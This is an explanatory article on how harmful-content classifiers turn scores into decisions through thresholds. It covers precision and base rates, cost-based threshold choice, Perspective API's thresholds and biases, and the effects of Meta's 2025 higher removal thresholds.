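# Thresholds and coverage in harmful-content classifiers

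## How a score becomes a decision

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, such as a post, a photograph or a request to a chatbot, belongs to some category of harm. Social media companies run classifiers on what their users publish, and AI companies run them on what people ask their models and what the models answer. The classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the item is more likely to be harmful. Someone must then choose a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. The operator may block a flagged item, hide it behind a warning or send it to a human reviewer.

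Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. Roughly speaking, a new item scores high when its embedding is close to those of harmful training examples.

Many platforms buy their scores from outside companies and write only the decision rule themselves. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image that scores 0.94 for weapons, 0.92 for blood, 0.16 for rude gestures and 0.06 for pills. The image is harmful under two platforms' policies and harmless under a third's. The scores also do not share a scale, so 0.42 may be high enough to act on for one category and too low for another. *Characterizing Bluesky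 Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier and turns the scores into labels by fixed rules. In the published version of those rules, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is 0.96 or more.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing the system's decision with the truth about an item gives four possible outcomes. A flagged item is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is harmless. An item that passes is a false negative, or miss, if it is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless. The "truth" here is a human judgement, and people disagree. When two of the Bluesky auditors sorted 2,000 posts into safe and unsafe, they agreed on 1,827 and left the other 173 to a third colleague.

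Four ratios describe the outcomes, and they differ in what they divide by:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, before any flagging.

A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 1% of the flags are wrong. Suppose a service carries 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Its operator is choosing between a lower threshold, A, and a higher one, B.

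| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 37.5% |

Threshold A catches 90% of harmful messages, but about 11 of every 12 messages it flags are harmless. Raising the threshold to B removes 90% of these false alarms but misses 300 harmful messages that A catches.

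### Why the base rate governs precision

The low precision at threshold A is no sign of a bad classifier. It comes from the 999,000 harmless messages, because 1% of a very large number is still a large number. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, in which π is the base rate:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

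The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the odds before flagging, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. Threshold A multiplies the odds by 90 (0.90 / 0.01), so starting odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999. Threshold B multiplies them by 600. If half of all messages were harmful, threshold A would have a precision of 99%, even though the classifier is unchanged.

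Real base rates are far below half. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. At those rates, a classifier with threshold A's recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 21% on hateful tweets and about 2% on violently hateful ones.

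This is why results on a collection rich in harmful items are a poor guide to performance on live traffic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), nearly all the AI models tested flagged more than 90% of posts that moderators had already acted on. On randomly chosen posts, human annotators flagged 2.4%, while several of the same models flagged between 20% and 55%, depending on the examples in their prompts. If the annotators were right, at least seven in eight of those models' flags were false alarms. The same problem appeared in the image-detector study. At a base rate of 1%, its combined detector had a precision of 0.13, compared with 0.57 for one of the single detectors, because the combined detector's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

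### Coverage, overall and by kind of harm

Coverage means how much of the range of harm a system catches, and the word has two senses. It can mean recall over all harmful items together, which is how Tonneau and colleagues use it for the share of hateful tweets that a system sends to a reviewer. It can also mean recall within each category of harm. High overall recall can hide very low recall for a rare category. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 harmful messages are insults and 50 are attempts at extremist recruitment. If a classifier catches 895 insults and 5 recruitment messages at some threshold, overall recall is 90%, but recall for recruitment is 10%.

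Bluesky shows a gap of this sort in practice. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 27 unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. Ten of the 27 showed the kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, chiefly sexual and graphic images, and all 6 labelled posts were among them. The other 17 were of kinds that human moderators label, such as rudeness and threats, and Bluesky had labelled none of these. The counts are tiny, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is still plausible because moderators mostly see what users report.

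### The ROC curve and one point on it

As the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, recall and the false positive rate both rise from 0 to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Thresholds A and B are two points on one such curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in a single number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1.0 for a classifier that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one and 0.5 for one that ranks at random.

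But an operator works at one threshold, usually a strict one. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the plot matters, and that strip can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A second classifier could match the curve through A and B at a false positive rate of 1%, with 90% recall, but have only 10% recall at 0.1%. If the two curves agree everywhere to the right of A, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.01. Yet at threshold B's false positive rate, the first classifier catches 600 harmful messages and the second catches 100.

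In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind in real models. They asked language models to judge whether prompts and answers were safe, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Averaged over nine test datasets, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same AUROC with reasoning (0.882) as without (0.879). But at a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. For a smaller model that the researchers had trained specially for the task, reasoning lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%, even though it raised overall accuracy.

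Reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one case, it raised the estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe from 9% to 99%. Once enough harmless items score close to 1, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful items.

AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, because recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within a single class. For rare harms, researchers therefore often plot precision against recall instead. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which is a respectable ranking. But with a base rate of 0.29%, only about one in twenty tweets in that top 3.2% would be hateful. No threshold they tried gave both high precision and high recall. They concluded that the scores were suitable for prioritizing tweets for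 human review but not for removing them automatically.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Changing the threshold moves a classifier along a fixed curve, trading false positives against false negatives. Improving the classifier moves the curve, giving higher recall at the same false positive rate. Son and colleagues treat these as separate ways to improve moderation. They chose to work on thresholds because better predictions are often hard to get and new thresholds require far fewer resources.

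Changing the threshold takes little effort, so it is a good place to start, but it doesn't improve how a classifier ranks content. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied how to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee on false alarms when screening emails for phishing and spam. The guarantee did not improve the ranking of the emails, a limit they summarize as "Calibration is not discrimination." Averaging three separate scores from the same language model did improve the ranking, raising recall from 28.5% to 73.2% while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

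The right fix for a missed item depends on its score. Singh and colleagues took 336 automatically labelled Bluesky images and used embeddings to find the most similar unlabelled post to each among 40 million. They then ran these posts through Bluesky's published rules and read the ones that the rules did not flag. Thirty-six of those were unsafe. In 22 of them, a score that the rules use lay between 0.55 and the threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms. In the other 14, no score that the rules use was close to its threshold. The image classifier had given high scores only in categories that the rules don't use, such as cleavage. No reasonable change to the existing thresholds would have caught those 14 posts, so they needed a new rule.

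### Pricing the errors

Where on the curve should an operator sit? If the scores are calibrated and the errors have known costs, there is an exact answer.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the items scoring 0.8 are harmful. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting. They reprint a table from 1920 in which a forecaster gave rain a chance of between 40% and 49% on fifteen occasions. Rain fell on eight of them, or 53%, so the forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts. Calibration is also separate from ranking. Squaring every score keeps the items in the same order and leaves the ROC curve and AUROC unchanged, but it breaks calibration, because items that scored 0.8 now score 0.64 and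 80% of them are still harmful.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold by comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the item alone costs p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

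(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Add p × C_FP to both sides, divide by C_FP + C_FN, and the condition becomes p ≥ t*, where

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.5. The machine-learning library scikit-learn also uses 0.5 by default, but according to its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, this is probably not the best choice for a given task. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the operator should flag messages that are 98% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that refusing a large bank-card transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate.

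The rule also applies to the choice between thresholds A and B. Lowering the threshold from B to A catches 300 more harmful messages but adds 8,991 false alarms, about 30 for each extra catch. Threshold A is therefore better if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if a miss is only 10 times as bad.

One obstacle to using this is that the probability has to be right for the traffic at hand. Elkan also worked out how a probability should change when the base rate does, provided that harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same as before. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on data of which half is harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In the stream of a million messages, where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, which is a probability of less than 1% that the message is harmful. An operator who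 set the threshold at 0.02 on the raw scores would flag messages with almost no evidence that they were harmful.

The other obstacle is deciding how bad each kind of error is, such as how many wrongly hidden posts are as bad as one unseen suicide threat. These values are easy to get wrong even in banking, where outcomes are measured in money. A well-known set of German loan data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan showed that these costs contradict each other. A refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one should have the same cost, not 1 and 0.

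### False positive budgets

An operator who can't decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss can often still say how many they can tolerate overall. This limit, expressed as the highest acceptable false positive rate, is called a false positive budget, and it determines the threshold. The budget often depends on how many alarms staff can review. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), on finding malicious circuits in computer chips, describes security teams that allow "at most k false alarms per 1,000 gates inspected". Bista and colleagues calculate that if a team screens 50,000 emails a day and 1% are phishing, a false positive rate of 1% means reading about 500 legitimate emails a day, and a rate of 1.5% means about 750. For chatbots, the limit more often depends on users' patience. Chegini and colleagues argue that a safety filter that blocked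 10% of innocent queries would drive people away, and that practical systems often need a false positive rate below 1%.

Setting a threshold to meet a limit on the false-positive rate requires only a sample of harmless items. With 10,000 items and a limit of 0.1%, at most ten may be flagged, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score. Because so few items score above the threshold, the true false-positive rate can be noticeably higher or lower than the limit by chance. Where a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious items to one that uses more, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, each stage needs its own threshold.

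Choosing a threshold to fit a review budget still involves weighing misses against false alarms. An operator who picks threshold B over threshold A because reviewers cannot read 10,000 messages is acting as if one miss matters less than 30 false alarms. A budget also does not guarantee any particular recall. In the chip study, the better of two detectors found 55.6% of the malicious circuits at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

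### Conservative about what?

Researchers often call a threshold "conservative", but they do not all mean the same thing. Singh and colleagues blame some of Bluesky's misses on a conservative threshold, meaning one that flags too little. Bista and colleagues use the word similarly when they call one setting too conservative to deploy because its recall had dropped to 56.4%. But in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), "overly conservative moderation decisions" are decisions that block too much, for example by keeping an advertiser away from innocent content.

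A conservative threshold errs toward the mistake the operator fears less, so it can be high or low. An operator who fears silencing people sets it high and flags little, while one who fears missing harmful content sets it low and flags a lot. A political forum with a threshold of 0.98 and a children's app with a threshold of 0.02 could both call their thresholds conservative.

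## Perspective API: one toxicity score, many thresholds

Perspective API is a free service that estimates how toxic text will seem to readers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 for publishers and forums that get more comments than their staff can read. Before The New York Times adopted Perspective, it could moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles and had to disable them on the rest, according to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. It also became a standard research tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it.

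### What a score of 0.8 means

An operator sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective can also return separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

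Between three and ten people judged each training comment, according to Jigsaw documentation that appears in *Google*, a set-up guide for another moderation tool, ModsysML. A comment's label is the share of raters who called it toxic, so if six of ten did, the label is 0.6. A score of 0.8 is therefore a prediction that eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone finds rude should outscore a veiled threat that half of readers take for a joke.

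Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores mean this in practice. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, a much larger share than on real sites. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 2.5% of two million comments from news sites were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant exactly a 90% probability of toxicity on the half-toxic dataset (odds of 9 to 1), Elkan's correction for the base rate would lower that probability to about 19% on the news sites (odds of 9 to 39).

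*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. Five trained annotators judged each of 1,000 tweets, which were spread evenly over the range of scores. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899. But when a tweet scored 0.7, the probability that most annotators called it toxic was only about 0.2.

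Fitting a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies corrected much of this. On tweets held out from the fitting, the mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.25 to 0.06. But such a curve depends on the annotators, and the number of tweets these five labeled toxic in the same thousand ranged from 12 to 103.

### From 0.5 to 0.95

Jigsaw let its users choose the threshold, and its advice depended on what would happen to a flagged comment. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher that reads every comment might spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because, according to its research programme, Conversation AI, "the models make too many errors". According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI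 designed to detect toxicity*, most users chose thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

Makers of forum software built similar thresholds into their products. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for publishers, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to edit, and if it still scores above the threshold, it goes to a moderator. The forum software company Discourse suggests a lower threshold in its plugin for warning the author than for alerting moderators. This is sensible because a needless warning is less of a burden than a needless review.

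Researchers who test language models commonly use a threshold of 0.5. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences. Testers give a model the first part of a sentence and count how often its continuation scores above 0.5. A data-filtering tool from OpenDCAI also discards text above 0.5 by default, although Jigsaw recommended far higher thresholds for filtering because low ones make bias more likely.

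| Use | Threshold | What happens to text that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Small moderation team, Jigsaw's advice | 0.9 | Moderators review it |
| Social science, Jigsaw's advice | 0.7 or 0.9 | Researchers count it as toxic |
| Filtering training data, Jigsaw's advice | 0.9 or 0.95 | Developers discard it |
| Coral | 0.8 | Author gets a warning, then a moderator decides |
| Discourse | 0.85 and 0.9 | Author gets a warning at 0.85, moderators an alert at 0.9 |
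| OpenDCAI | 0.5 | The tool discards it |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.5 | Researchers count it as toxic |

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many tweets count as toxic. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored 5 million US political tweets and found that about 1% scored above 0.9, 3% above 0.8 and 10% above 0.5. In small samples, it can decide the result. Vidgen and colleagues found that one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets above 0.8 and ten above 0.7.

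### One threshold for people who disagree

If a score predicts the share of readers who will object to a comment, some readers will disagree with the decisions made at any single threshold. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, measured how much people differ in judging toxicity. They recruited 17,280 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each to rate 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" toxic. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and each received five ratings. The researchers took most of the comments from the middle and upper-middle of Perspective's range, where raters in a pilot had disagreed most. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

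All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of comments. Among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, the median rater called just 51% toxic, and between 0.8 and 0.9 the figure was 37%. The uneven sampling can't explain these low figures, since each comes from within one band of scores. The strict definition of toxic may partly explain them, because a rater who answered "slightly toxic" counted as disagreeing with Perspective but might well have said yes to the simpler question Jigsaw asked its own raters. Harmless swearing also contributed. It appeared in 82 of 100 comments that Perspective had most overrated, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83.

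Some of the disagreement was related to people's backgrounds. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted as for those who hadn't, perhaps because they had become used to it.

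Kumar and colleagues then tested personal thresholds. Participants had said which comments they would not want to see, and for each person the researchers picked the threshold with the best F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Average accuracy was 68%, compared with 37% for the best shared threshold, which they report as an 86% improvement. The median personal threshold was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which hides everything. Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The gain is given as 22% in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results show 20.6% for age and no gain for politics or LGBTQ+ identity.

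The 86% figure overstates the benefit of personal thresholds. The shared threshold maximized F1 rather than accuracy, and it hid most of the sample. Participants wanted to hide only 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right more often than not. Each personal threshold was also set from only 20 ratings, and Kumar and colleagues describe no separate ratings for testing it. Jigsaw built Tune, an experimental browser extension listed in its *Research*, on the idea of personal thresholds. Tune lets people choose how much toxicity they see.

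### Identity terms and dialect

Perspective's best-known false positives were ordinary sentences about someone's identity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2018) studied why a sentence such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw's slides from a 2019 Data Council talk showed harmless sentences about identity with scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.46. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give the example of toxicity classifiers rating "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". These errors come from the training data, where words like "gay", "muslim" and "black" appear disproportionately in abusive comments, so the model learns to treat the words themselves as evidence of abuse.

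Dialect causes the same problem. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In one dataset, 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect were wrongly flagged as offensive, according to a summary by the University of Washington's Allen School (2019). That figure does not measure Perspective, but VentureBeat reports that the researchers found Perspective was also more likely to label Black users' tweets offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

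A single threshold turns such shifts in score into different false positive rates. Suppose that mentioning being gay adds 0.2 to the score of any harmless comment. A threshold of 0.8 then flags harmless comments with that mention if they would otherwise have scored at least 0.6. If 1% of harmless comments normally reach 0.8 and 4% reach 0.6, the false positive rate is 4% for comments that mention being gay and 1% for other comments. An operator could raise the threshold for comments that contain the word "gay", but then attacks on gay people that use the word would also need a higher score to be caught.

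Recall can also differ between groups. Of 100 comments that Kumar and colleagues' participants rated much more toxic than Perspective did, 39 attacked women, minorities or LGBTQ+ people. Scores vary by language too. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, below every threshold in the table, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

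Jigsaw's first remedy was to add 4,620 harmless examples to a training set of 127,820 comments, so that identity terms would appear more often in non-toxic sentences. This works best for words that developers think to list, and the features of a dialect are much harder to list.

Jigsaw reported in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that its original bias measure fails when the share of toxic comments differs between groups, as it usually does in real data. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues replaced it with several measures that compare how scores are distributed in each group, without fixing a threshold.

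Jigsaw also concentrated on reducing false positives at the high thresholds that most customers used, which helped researchers working at 0.5 less. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure the remaining disparities but can't explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

### Which comments people should review

When moderators can't read everything, they are usually shown the highest-scoring comments. Kivlichan and colleagues, at Jigsaw and Google, tried sending them the comments the model was least certain about. They measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. This value is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A review will seldom change the decision on a comment at 0.97, which is probably toxic, but is more likely to change it on a comment at 0.5.

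The benefit follows from a simple formula:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + (share of comments reviewed × share of those that the model had wrong)

If a model is 95% accurate, and moderators review 10% of comments and correct the model on 30% of them, accuracy rises to 98%. The researchers trained several models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on a million comments from news sites, where the topics and language were different. Reviewing the comments the models were uncertain about consistently worked better than reviewing the highest-scoring ones.

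The experiment used simulated moderators who never made mistakes, an assumption that is least realistic for these comments. In Kumar and colleagues' pilot, raters agreed least, at 65% to 68%, on comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The strategy also moderates comments that score near 1 without human review, although Jigsaw had told its customers not to rely on fully automated moderation.

### What disappears with the toxic posts

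Removing toxic posts also changes which subjects people see discussed, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Habibi and colleagues measured this by turning each of their 5 million tweets into an embedding of 768 numbers. They compared the set of embeddings before and after removal using the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows when the set's average moves or its spread changes.

Removing tweets at random made almost no difference to the embeddings. Removing the 3% that scored above 0.8 for toxicity changed them about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. About 96% of the change came from the spread of the embeddings, which shrank because the toxic tweets were often also unusual in content.

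To check whether the result arose simply because toxic wording has its own region among the embeddings, the researchers subtracted everything in the embeddings that the toxicity score could predict. The result hardly changed. Among the topics, insults against politicians lost the largest share of tweets, followed by racism and Donald Trump.

The distance doesn't measure whether the lost tweets were worth keeping, and the simulation doesn't account for users who rewrite posts to get under the threshold. Habibi and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, reword the tweets that scored above 0.5. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the content changed less than when the tweets were removed.

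### Fixed thresholds, moving scores

A threshold of 0.8 means the same thing only as long as the model stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for keeping no public record of changes and not letting users stay on an older version. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw recalibrated the scores so that 0.8 would remain a useful threshold after each update, but recalibration could not keep scores the same for every kind of text.

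Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far Perspective API's scores had moved by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The dataset's published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" went from 0.87 to 0.01, and some misspelled obscenities went from about 0.2 to 0.9. But a forum with a fixed threshold could have seen its flags rise or fall even though its users and settings had not changed.

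Changes in Perspective's scores also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 language models at different times and kept the Perspective scores from each test. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the main toxicity measure. They recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a model is added to the benchmark. If those scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too. A forum could use the same check to learn when its threshold needs resetting.

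Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Customers who switch to another classifier will need to set a new threshold, since a cutoff of 0.8 may flag far more or far less content on the new classifier's scale. Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit every community. Discourse found that Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, worked for forums with no tolerance for toxicity but flagged too much in more lenient ones.

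To preserve a point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They advise new projects to use models that anyone can download and keep, so that a provider cannot change the scores or withdraw them.

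## Meta: more confidence required before removing posts

Unlike Jigsaw, which let its customers choose their own thresholds, Meta sets the thresholds for Facebook and Instagram itself. In January 2025 it announced changes meant to remove fewer posts by mistake. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the changes in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) as a return to the company's "roots around free expression". Meta has since published figures on wrongful removals and missed content, which makes the change a rare public test of raising thresholds on a very large platform.

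### What changed

According to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), its automated systems now concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta relies on users to report a post before it acts. It also tuned its systems to generally require "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post.

Meta explained its reasons in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would be a precision of 80% to 90%, or 100,000 to 200,000 wrongful removals per million. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks.

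Besides raising thresholds, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. Switching a classifier off is equivalent to setting its threshold so high that it flags nothing. Unlike a higher threshold, better signals can improve a classifier's ROC curve.

The new policy has exceptions. Meta still looks for bullying and hides it from teenagers without waiting for a report. In countries facing conflict or crisis, it may also keep searching for less severe violations, as it did for hateful conduct in Libya.

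### How Meta counts misses and mistakes

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, the share of content views that show something against its rules. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that reviewers label the content in a sample of views. If 20 of every 10,000 views show violating content, prevalence is 0.20%. A violating post counts once for each view, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing. Meta usually gives a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, to reflect sampling error. The measure leaves out private conversations.

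Meta used to emphasize another number, the proactive rate, which is the share of the content it acts on that it found before anyone reported it. For hate speech, this had passed 97% by 2021. But in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta pointed out that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric.

Prevalence depends on how much violating content people post as well as on recall. Suppose violating posts would get 100 of every 10,000 views if Meta removed nothing, and removals prevent 90 of those views. Prevalence is then 0.10%. It doubles if removals prevent only 80 of those views, or if people post twice as much violating content and Meta still prevents 90% of the views.

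Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that Meta estimates its precision by having people review again a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, and its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why it does this separately for each kind of violation. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 60% precision, overall precision would still be 94%, because the 3.2 million posts wrongly removed for violence and incitement would barely affect the average.

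### Fewer mistakes, more violent content

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Less than 0.1% of everything people posted was removed by mistake. This figure is far lower than the error rate among removals, which was up to roughly one in ten, because it measures the same errors as a share of all content.

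By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of wrong removals on Instagram had therefore fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% in three quarters, while Facebook's had hardly changed. Both platforms' precision is now above the 80% to 90% that Meta estimated for December 2024, but that estimate was rough and may not have covered the same kinds of removal.

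In the first quarter of 2025, Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of it before users did. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports from Meta's charts that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, and that its spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Users appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts. Fewer mistakes could explain both declines, but fewer removals would also lead to fewer appeals.

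Prevalence on Facebook changed as follows. Some of Meta's quarterly summaries give only the direction of a change, and the latest one compares the end of 2025 directly with the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content | Bullying and harassment | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | 0.07–0.08% | People shared more of both; work to reduce mistakes also raised violent content |
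| Q2 2025 | Increased | Little change | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Increased | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Little change | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Little change | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in a year and a half. The prevalence of bullying rose much less, and in early 2025 it was no higher than the 0.08% that Meta (2022) reported for the third quarter of 2022.

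Meta's own explanations are the best evidence that stricter requirements for removal let more harm through. In the second quarter of 2025, it attributed the rise in violent content to changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to counter the rise. Prevalence fell by about a fifth at the end of the year, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjustments in proactive detection.

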